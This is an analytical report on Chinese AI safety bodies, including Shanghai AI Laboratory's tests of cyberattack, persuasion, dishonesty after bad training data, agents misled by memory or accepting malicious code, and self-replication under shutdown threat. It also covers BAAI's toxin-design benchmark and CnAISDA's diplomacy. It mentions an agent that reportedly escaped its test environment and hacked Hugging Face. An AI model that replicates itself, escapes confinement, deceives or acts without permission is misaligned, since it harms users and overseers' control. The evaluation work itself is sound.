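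The main cyber test, PACEbench, has 32 simulated targets. Seventeen are single machines with a known flaw, seven are groups of machines that may include harmless ones, five are chains in which the agent must break into one machine to reach the next, and three sit behind up-to-date defences. Ten models had up to five attempts at each target. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the groups and chains than to single machines.

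Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Claude's score on single machines corresponds to ten of the 17 targets, and GPT-5.2's to seven. Harmless machines made the task much harder, because agents wasted time on them or failed to identify the vulnerable one. No model completed the longest chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine and then lost track of the larger goal.

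The report gives conflicting results for the defended targets. According to the text, no model succeeded, but the table shows one success out of three each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, the two highest scores fall to about 0.27 and 0.21. If the table is right, some models could already get past current defences in January 2026, which would be the report's most important cyber result.

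To reduce the risk, the team proposes a loop in which one AI agent attacks a piece of software and another repairs it using the attacker's report. After five rounds, the defender had fixed 90% of the test cases without breaking the software. A comparison system of cooperating agents broke the service in as many as 60% of cases because it dealt with flaws by disabling features. The loop also used over 18% fewer tokens (the units of text that determine a model's running cost). It makes the repaired software harder to attack but does not limit a model's ability to attack unrepaired software.

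The new persuasion tests used other AI models as the audience. Ten models reversed another model's attitude in 82% to 99% of conversations and changed its vote in 65% to 94%. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes and the highest at changing votes. Persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on the task, and a single threshold for it would be hard to justify.

As a remedy, the team proposes training models to resist persuasion. It used 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about why a person might hold firm, and then rewarded models for keeping their position. The average change of opinion fell by 49% in a 32-billion-parameter model. The reported fall for a 7-billion-parameter model was 62%, although the individual results in the report's table average about 60%. This training could protect AI agents that negotiate or vote on someone's behalf,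 but it does not protect people, whose opinions were the original concern.

### Dishonesty from bad training data

Version 1.5 also adds a test of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The team fine-tuned four open-weight models on answers about mathematics, code or medicine that contained either subtle or severe errors. Afterwards, the models were more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Subtle errors, which a data check is most likely to miss, often did as much harm as severe ones, and sometimes more.

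In a second experiment, simulated users rated conversations, and the team trained models on those that biased users preferred. Though no one had deliberately added harmful material to the data, this also made the models more dishonest, especially when they imitated the preferred conversations.

The team then mixed bad medical answers into clean training data, in shares from 50% down to 1%. Even at 1%, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had a dishonesty rate about 30 percentage points higher than the original model's, and the increase for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B was 24 points. Cleaner data reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so the team calls data cleaning necessary but insufficient.

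The 1% figure needs a better comparison before anyone relies on it, because the baseline is the original model, which had received none of this extra training. The team planned a control with clean data only, but the results they discuss begin at 1%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so some of the 30 points may not come from the bad answers. The steady decline from 50% to 1% is better evidence that the bad answers matter. The team also notes that they tested only three subjects, relied on simulated users and did not study large-scale reinforcement learning from human feedback.

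### Agents that change their own memory and tools

The team tested for misevolution, its term for an agent becoming less safe as it builds up its own memory and tools. In the memory test, the agent could consult a record of earlier actions and the feedback they had received. A customer service agent might learn from this record that refunds please customers, and then offer one without permission. The team used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the responses were safe.

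Another test offered agents 371 code repositories containing malicious code and measured how often they used the code instead of refusing it. The proposed mitigation in both tests was a written safety reminder. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe for six of the models. The memory figures are averages of the four fields.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Memory and reminder | Malicious code | Malicious code and reminder |
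|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 62.5 | 32.5 | 83.7 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.5 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 94.1 | 64.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 88.4 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 88.2 | 86.8 |

Memory made every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less safe, ten of the 11 tested. The effect is too large to be chance, but small differences between models mean little because each field apparently had only ten cases. The cases gave the agent a list of experiences, so they show what a misleading memory does, not how often a working agent would acquire one.

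The team concludes that reminders offer only superficial protection. That is fair for memory, but too pessimistic for malicious code, where a reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's failures from 95% to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also improved greatly. Grok-4 and all six Chinese models that the team tested with the reminder still accepted malicious code at least 60% of the time. The first three models could evidently detect the danger but did not check for it by default. For the others, the developer would need to change the model or block untrusted code by other means. In a third test, agents reused their own unsafe tools in 24% to 56% of cases, and the reminder usually helped less. The team acknowledges that it has no defence that works in all these situations.

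The team was more optimistic about agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an agent edit the file of its own basic instructions. After 48 hours, the team gave four models an instruction file that one of them, MiniMax-M2.1, had rewritten during the experiment, then tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell for every model, with the largest drop from 53% to 33%, and the team concluded that self-modification may not reduce safety.

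This evidence is thin. For two of the four models, the improvement amounts to a single attack out of 30. Three of the models received MiniMax's file rather than one they had written themselves, so the test shows that one cautious file helped but provides little evidence about self-modification in general. The authors suggest that the agents became warier because many popular Moltbook posts were about safety and attacks. A forum focused on other topics could have the opposite effect. They also note that they examined only open-weight models and this one file, although OpenClaw agents store what they learn in several other places.

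### Copying under threat of shutdown

The new replication test used the models of July 2025, while the rest of version 1.5 covers newer ones. In this test, an automated process kept shutting down parts of the agent's service to save resources. Starting more copies in the same place only delayed the problem. To solve it, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process would not shut down.

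The team tested 21 versions of the models, counting some models twice, with and without reasoning. Eighteen launched at least one new copy in some of their runs, but only seven set up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning set one up most often, in 70% of runs. OpenAI's o4-mini launched copies in every run but never set up a separate service. The report calls Gemini 2.5 Flash the most alarming because it made too many copies in 80% of runs and solved the problem in only 20%.

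Liu and colleagues describe these results in terms of survival and escape, which goes beyond what the test can show. The team instructed the agent to keep its service available and to take appropriate measures if copies disappeared. Starting a new service was the correct response, and the team scored it as completing the task. An agent that wanted to survive would have acted the same way as one that merely followed instructions. The excess copies are better evidence of a safety problem, since the task didn't require them. In the case the report describes in detail, the agent also started its copy from a ready-made package on the same cluster, which is much easier than moving its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control.

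The introduction to version 1.5 proposes mitigations for the other four areas but none for self-replication.

### Whether the tests understate what models can do

A capability test can underestimate a model if too little effort goes into getting its best performance. PACEbench limits the agent to 80 or 150 steps and five attempts, while a determined attacker could continue for weeks and step in whenever the agent got stuck. PACEbench also includes harmless machines and working defences to avoid overstating the danger. These make the test more realistic, but for a warning line, underestimating the danger is worse than overstating it.

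Grok-4's result suggests that weak prompting or a poor setup affected the scores. It scored 0.012 overall and solved about one single-machine target, while the much smaller Seed-OSS-36B solved about five. Grok-4 was a leading model in 2025, so it more likely refused to take part or had a problem with the agent software than lacked the skill. The report names Seed-OSS as the weakest model, apparently overlooking the lower scores of both Grok-4 and Kimi K2. The team also found that models sometimes succeeded with brief guidance after failing with detailed guidance, which is another sign that testing with one set of instructions doesn't show the most a model can do.

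According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic reported that someone had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. That same year, every model in the Shanghai tests was rated green for cyber offence. The tests required a fully autonomous attack. An attack with some human help is easier, but it is also a more likely form of misuse.

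### How far the results still hold

By December 2026, the cyber results, including the green zone of July 2025 and the failed attack chains of January 2026, were too out of date to be a guide to current models. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk in their own tests, and that scientists expect the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to spread within months, partly through open models with weak safeguards. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that the indices on its risk monitor had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold.

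The replication results are also dated. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts, which fits the view that the Shanghai agents were mostly carrying out their assigned tasks. The findings about bad data and misleading memory may stay relevant longer because they concern how models learn and use information rather than the limits of their skill, but the tests would need to be repeated on newer models to confirm this.

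The laboratory acknowledges that its results go out of date. Version 1.5 gives rapid progress in AI as a reason for the update. It cites an estimate by METR, a US organisation that tests AI, that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. Even at that pace, that length would have more than doubled between the end of testing and December 2026. AI45Lab listed version 1.5 as current in spring 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared.

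### Grading other developers' models

A laboratory that builds models has an obvious reason to set risk thresholds that its own models would pass. Neither report rules this out, because neither includes the laboratory's own models among those tested. The reports describe how Claude and Qwen behave when an automated process threatens to shut them down, but not how the laboratory's Intern models do.

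The results for other developers' models show no obvious national bias, and the laboratory probably wasn't trying to flatter its domestic industry. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for cyberattacks but was also the only model that a misleading memory didn't affect, and that the Chinese models did badly on malicious code.

The larger weakness is that the zones don't bind anyone. A typical safety framework sets out how a company will manage the risks of its own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says these frameworks usually include risk thresholds, commitments to pause and rules about who decides. It argues that outside assessment can expose gaps in them and push companies to fix them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve developers with such policies, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is not among them. The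 laboratory's reports instead apply its framework to models from companies that never agreed to follow it. If one of those models fell in the red zone, the laboratory could publish the result but not make the company suspend anything.

The laboratory could make its grading more credible by publishing results for its own models and having a group other than Concordia AI repeat the tests. According to Zhou Bowen's university page on Chen and colleagues' report, international AI safety institutions have adopted the work, but the page lists none of them. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, because the laboratory's DeepSafe software includes benchmarks used for the framework.

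## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), known in Chinese as Zhiyuan, is a nonprofit that develops AI models and the software to run them. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* mentions some technical safety work at BAAI but concludes that it has probably contributed most by promoting international cooperation. The survey therefore recommends BAAI to foreign safety institutes only for cooperation, while recommending Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research as well.

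BAAI opened on November 14, 2018, 20 months before the Shanghai laboratory. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and Beijing's mayor, Chen Jining, attended, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). Accounts of who founded it differ slightly. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) names the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government, with support from universities and companies. The Beijing Municipal Government names its own science and technology commission and Haidian District, where most of the city's big universities are. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) says the ministry and the city provided guidance, so the commission and the district probably did the practical work. The city also funds BAAI.

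*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was BAAI's first head and later became its chairman, and that he was writing about advanced AI and its safety as early as 2015. Wang Zhongyuan is now president. Unlike CAICT, BAAI is not part of a ministry, but it is unclear how far the ministry or the city can steer its research.

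BAAI seems to work largely through scientists employed elsewhere. The city government says BAAI "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers in its first three years. The wiki article *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* puts BAAI's staff at about 100 in 2023. A staff that size is unlikely to have written almost 500 papers a year, so university researchers probably wrote most of them with BAAI's support. This makes it hard to say which safety research is BAAI's own.

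### Models, chips and one safety agent

Most of BAAI's visible work has little to do with safety. It became known for WuDao, one of China's first large language models. At its annual conference in June 2026, it showed at least five newer models, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026). They cover images and video, brain signals, drug discovery, robots and predicting physical events. It also presented FlagOS 2.1, open-source software that lets the same AI model run on 32 types of chip from 18 manufacturers, which is useful to an institution under US export controls.

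BAAI also launched four AI agents, according to *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026), a report in a Chinese financial newspaper. One helps doctors read heart scans, one does scientific research and one is a personal assistant. The fourth looks for biological risks by imitating an attacker and searching for weak points where another AI agent would reveal dangerous knowledge or help design a harmful protein. HyperAI Super Neural adds that this agent links computer simulation to laboratory validation, which would be an advance on most AI biosecurity tests, but neither account gives results. The biological risk agent was the only safety product among these ten models, agents and software releases.

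### The safety center and FlagSafe

BAAI has an LLM (large language model) Safety Center. It existed by April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025) listed one of its researchers, but its founding date and size are unclear. Yang Yaodong, a professor at Peking University, is BAAI's chief scientist for LLM safety, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*. BAAI also has a center for AI ethics and sustainable development. In May 2019, BAAI issued the Beijing AI Principles, which cover the research, use and governance of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*.

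In May 2026, BAAI and at least six partners released FlagSafe, a platform that brings together several safety research projects. The partners include Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists three areas of work: attacking models to find their weaknesses, defending them, and examining their internal workings. Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepSight tools, released three months earlier, have similar aims. Taibo's brief report doesn't specify which risks FlagSafe measures or which models it has tested.

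### Testing whether models can design toxins

Much more detail is available about SPIKE-Bench, a biosecurity benchmark that Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) published in August in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. Yang and Dai Juntao are among the 11 authors and list both Peking University and BAAI as affiliations. Eight of the others list only Peking University, so the benchmark is mainly the university's work.

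SPIKE-Bench examines the proteins that models write when asked for a toxin, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests cover hazardous knowledge. A protein sequence is a string of letters, and neither a lay reader nor a language model can easily tell a dangerous one from gibberish. The best AI judge the team tried caught only 17.5% of the sequences that specialised biology software flagged.

The team wrote 631 prompts based on database entries for natural toxins. Each describes what the protein should do instead of giving its database number, so that a model can't simply recite the entry. Every answer then goes through three filters:

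1. The compliance filter removes refusals.
2. The plausibility filter uses two protein models to check whether the sequence resembles natural toxins and is likely to fold into a stable shape.
3. The toxicity filter predicts from the sequence's composition whether it would be toxic.

The main result is the functional harmfulness rate (FHR):

*FHR = answers that pass all three filters ÷ all prompts*

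Among 32 models, the rate ran from zero to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. The table shows six of them, in per cent.

| Model | Prompts refused | Prompts that gave a sequence of valid length | FHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 69.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7 | 74.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0 | 71.9 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3 | 49.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | – | 0.0 |

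GPT-5.2 refused over two-fifths of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet their FHRs were almost equal. Qwen3-8B also refused none but rarely managed to write a protein. Quan and colleagues conclude that FHR depends more on a model's biological skill than on its safety training, and that refusals don't predict it (the correlation was −0.05).

That conclusion goes too far. All five models that refused more than 90% of the prompts had rates of 1.1% or less, and they include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are unlikely to lack the skill. Near-total refusal therefore works, at least against direct requests. The overall correlation hides this because many small models refuse nothing but also lack the skill. The 0.82 correlation between skill and FHR is partly built in, because the team measured skill by the share of prompts that produced a sequence of valid length, and an answer needs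 such a sequence to count towards FHR.

FHR is also only a prediction, since nobody made the proteins. The team cautions that passing the filters doesn't show that a sequence could be produced or would be potent. The toxicity filter removes very little, since it flagged as toxic about 95% of the sequences from a typical model with an FHR of 1% or more. However, each model received each prompt only once, and a persistent attacker might get further.

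The team built BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that screens requests before they reach the model. It cut FHR to 0.5% or less for all 32 models, while general-purpose filters were largely inadequate. As with Safin-1's Safety State, whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the second-highest FHR, is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the classifier.

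### A count against Shanghai

The best available comparison of BAAI with Shanghai AI Laboratory is *The State of AI Safety in China*, which is two years old. It describes notable technical papers, nearly all from the six months ending in spring 2024, and credits three to the Shanghai laboratory and none to BAAI. But it lists Yang's work, on at least two topics, under Peking University, and counting that work for BAAI would make the two totals nearly equal.

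The Shanghai laboratory has since become a much larger producer of safety research. It accounts for one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's latest count, which would be roughly 40 to 70 papers in the year to June 2026. There seems to be no similar figure for BAAI, and any count would depend on whether it included papers by people with two employers. It would also leave out any safety tests BAAI runs on FlagEval, its general platform for evaluating models. Still, the Shanghai laboratory has trained several models for safety and published a framework for severe risks, and BAAI has no obvious equivalent of either.

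### Safety at the annual conference

BAAI's conference is one of China's main AI events, and in 2023 and 2024 it had a forum on AI safety. The forum's speakers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

Speakers addressed safety at the opening ceremony of the June 2026 conference. Whitfield Diffie, who shared the Turing Award for his work on cryptography, argued for stronger confinement of AI agents and for formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how software will behave. Andrew Barto, who won the award for his work on reinforcement learning, warned about badly specified rewards. Diffie also talked with Li Chaozhuo, who researches AI security at BAAI, and was optimistic that people and AI would come to understand each other better.

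It is less clear how much attention safety got after that. Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, counts 25 seminars and 200 talks and conversations over two days. The topics Liu names are AI agents, world models, robots and AI "self-evolution". The last could cover the danger of AI improving itself without human control, but could equally be about how to make that happen.

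### The Beijing dialogue and its red lines

BAAI's best-known contribution to safety is helping the Safe AI Forum host the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) on March 10 and 11, 2024. The dialogues bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. *AI Safety in China #13*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan, and BAAI's leaders.

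The statement set five red lines, on autonomous self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. Shanghai AI Laboratory later adopted them in its AI-45° Law. The signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to a Financial Times report reposted on Slashdot. They compared the cooperation they wanted to the scientific and government contacts that helped prevent nuclear war.

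On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, by FAR.AI, a safety research group that also presents the dialogues on its website. The account doesn't name the officials or report any promise from them.

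At the next dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, participants proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could later set standards and check how each country enforced them, with access to markets as an incentive. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants also called for agreements on emergency preparedness, under which national safety authorities would commit to measures such as registering models.

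Dialogues followed in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the London statement warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute organised the London meeting. None of the four scientists who started the series works at BAAI.

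### Whether the convening had any influence

The dialogue's clearest effect is on research in Shanghai, where the laboratory cites the red lines and tests models for several of the same dangers. Safety researchers were already studying these dangers before 2024, so the dialogue probably helped the laboratory mainly by giving it a shared list of them and an authority to cite.

The evidence that the dialogues affected policy is weak. At Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting, Premier Li Qiang had already spoken of red lines that AI must not cross. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and might escape human control, a concern close to the red line on self-improvement. But its preface attributes the concern to recent technical progress and does not mention the dialogues. By September 2026, a standards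 committee could easily have reached that view without them.

BAAI's own share of any influence is even smaller, because the series began without it and the Safe AI Forum could have found another host. A government-backed host in Beijing probably added access to senior officials. That may have made the subject more respectable in China, although the effect would be hard to trace in documents.

### Zhang Hongjiang on safety spending

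In September 2026, Zhang Hongjiang, who founded BAAI and is still its founding chairman, said that AI models' abilities were growing at a frightening pace while global investment in keeping AI under control was far from adequate. He argued that developers should put more effort into testing whether models are reliable and secure, and less into making them more capable. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) introduces him by his current job, investment partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, so his remarks are not a statement of BAAI policy.

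Zhang's main example was an OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought AI might already have crossed some red lines. What worried him most was that nobody had designed the model to do harm and that it didn't recognise the risk in its own actions.

He compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes to safety. He called the comparison imperfect because satellites and seismometers can detect traces of nuclear tests, while AI is software that companies worldwide develop for profit. He concluded that countries need joint supervision because none can rely on the others to restrain themselves.

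Chinese experts had discussed a minimum level of funding for safety research by spring 2024. Zhang did not propose a figure or say how much China or BAAI spends, so his remarks are a judgement about priorities that can't be checked against a budget.

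## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese institutions, including BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, that represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. It holds conferences and has issued a statement of principles, but there is no public evidence that it has tested a model. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of the association and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

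### China outside the first network

China took part in the summits that led to the first safety institutes. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes, a vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, and China signed the final declaration. A year later, the US Commerce Department convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts attended part of the meeting, but China was not a member.

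DigiChina found no clear explanation for China's absence from the network. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese agencies may have been slow to agree on an unfamiliar kind of body. Officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a newsletter post by someone who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation saw the network as an attempt to standardise model testing within the West and exclude China. China also had no institute to send, which made it easier to leave out.

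A small group of Chinese academics and former officials wanted to change that. Its best-known members were Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who had all signed the red lines statement in Beijing, and Zeng Yi, who studies AI ethics and brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The idea came up in public at BAAI's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. The decision didn't specify which risks, but some observers took it as a sign that an institute would follow.

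Several groups then seemed to be competing for the role. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, Shanghai and Beijing founded city-backed safety laboratories, and websites appeared that purported to represent a national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA's Chinese name has the same meaning, so someone had chosen it at least five months before the launch. The delay was probably over who would lead the association and who would belong to it. Singer and colleagues say people in the field were debating both at the time.

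### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2025), which helped to organise the event, reports that more than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online. Xue chaired the meeting and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Tegmark argued that powerful systems should have to pass safety evaluations before release, as new medicines do. The programme also covered subjects other than safety, and Hu Guodong, from a laboratory of the industry ministry, spoke about AI in farming, industry and hospitals.

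The association also presented a document with six proposals. One would make the United Nations the main forum for AI governance, and another would have safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. Others concern the use of AI by terrorists, shared testing platforms and help for developing countries. The document also proposes that governments spend more on safety research, but gives no amount.

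The proposal's strongest passage differs between the English and Chinese versions. The English version calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. A threshold requires someone to measure a model against a limit, so the proposal was more demanding for foreign readers than for Chinese ones. The difference may only be due to loose translation. Neither version specifies who would do the measuring.

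### Association or network

CnAISDA's Chinese name includes the word *wangluo* (网络), or network. It links institutions that keep their own leaders and research plans, whereas an association would normally have its own officers and office. Singer and colleagues see this as an advantage for the government, which can draw on all the institutions without choosing a winner. Geopolitechs suggests that the form may instead reflect a lack of unified leadership among the institutions, or a government that has not settled on an approach. The rival bids of 2024 support this second reading, but both could be true, since a network is also a convenient way to end such a contest.

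The organisers may have left "network" out of the English name to prevent confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singer and colleagues also note that safety comes before development in the English name and after it in the Chinese, perhaps to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That is plausible, but the organisers weren't consistent, as the Tsinghua institute's English report on the launch uses both orders and puts development first in its headline.

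### The members

| Member | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Hosts the association's contact address; research on policy and safety testing |
| Peking University | Alignment research |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Alignment research and tests for severe risks |
| BAAI | Brings together scientists and AI developers |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Helped to organise the Paris launch |
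| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics and governance |
| CAICT | Model testing, standards and company safety commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Probably coordination, or a voice for industry |

CCID is the surprising member because it had little to do with AI safety. This research and support body under the industry ministry coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that it represents industrial development as a counterweight to the safety researchers.

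Neither of the city-backed safety laboratories founded in 2024 is a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng, who directs the Beijing one, is among the association's experts. No private AI companies are members, which excludes the developers of most leading Chinese models. TC260 is not a member either.

### Tsinghua and the ministries

CnAISDA's most prominent figures are at Tsinghua, as is its contact address. Yao heads the university's College of AI. Xue runs the Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 he chaired a science ministry committee that issued ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Fu leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and announced CnAISDA to English-language readers in a newspaper article, though CnAISDA's website did not list her in June 2025.

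The website listed ten experts when it launched but gave none of them a title. Besides Yao, Xue and Zeng, the association's leading figures include Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, according to an article by Singer and colleagues in AI Frontiers later in 2025. The association seems never to have announced a director.

CnAISDA's relation to the government is just as loose. Fu wrote that it had government support, but no official confirmed this until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng did so at the World AI Conference. Huo directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission might be the sponsor. Huo's statement makes that more likely, but he referred only to "the government". The industry ministry has a more obvious link, since it oversees both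 CAICT and CCID. A ministry could also support CnAISDA without supervising it, and no ministry appears to have said that CnAISDA answers to it.

### Events since the launch

The association's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls it the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Shanghai's executive vice mayor spoke. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, which Concordia AI thought significant because of CAICT's role in policy and standards.

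The plenary also produced a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. A new clause commits signatories to take part in international discussions of AI safety, which suits CnAISDA's purpose. The clause on frontier risks is now broader but vaguer, and no longer mentions AI agents or robots. CnAISDA's role was mainly to publicize the commitments. CAICT and an industry alliance had drafted the original version in 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and CAICT was still collecting examples of how companies carried them out.

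A year later, on July 18, 2026, the association organised a closed-door evening workshop at the same conference. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the Tsinghua institute's report, reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Yao described three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's ability to think. He also introduced a Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are.

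Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory did all the technical work described in the report. The participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards, but the report mentions no agreement or joint test. One topic was the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, so CnAISDA's own role may still have been under discussion 17 months after its launch.

The association seems to have produced little itself apart from these events and the Paris proposals. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, released at the same 2025 conference as the plenary, was not CnAISDA's work. Members also didn't need CnAISDA to work with foreigners. Singapore had already collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The association may be more useful to a member with fewer foreign contacts. In 2024, *Chinese AI Safety Institute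 Counterparts* found that Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted more international engagement but had few examples of it. CnAISDA's events have since given the laboratory an audience of foreign officials and researchers.

### The talks with the United States

A body that represents China abroad got its clearest opportunity in May 2026, when presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks for two years. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

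CnAISDA has no visible part in the new U.S.-China AI dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's foreign ministry announced the agreement. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese expert opinion doesn't mention the association, though it cites Fu and two researchers from her center as individuals. One of them, Xiao Qian, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and parallel exercises for AI emergencies, and CnAISDA's members could contribute to both.

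Fu's center also has a much older channel to Washington. It has held unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). There had been 14 rounds, according to the Chinese edition. CnAISDA's leaders may therefore influence the government talks without using the association.

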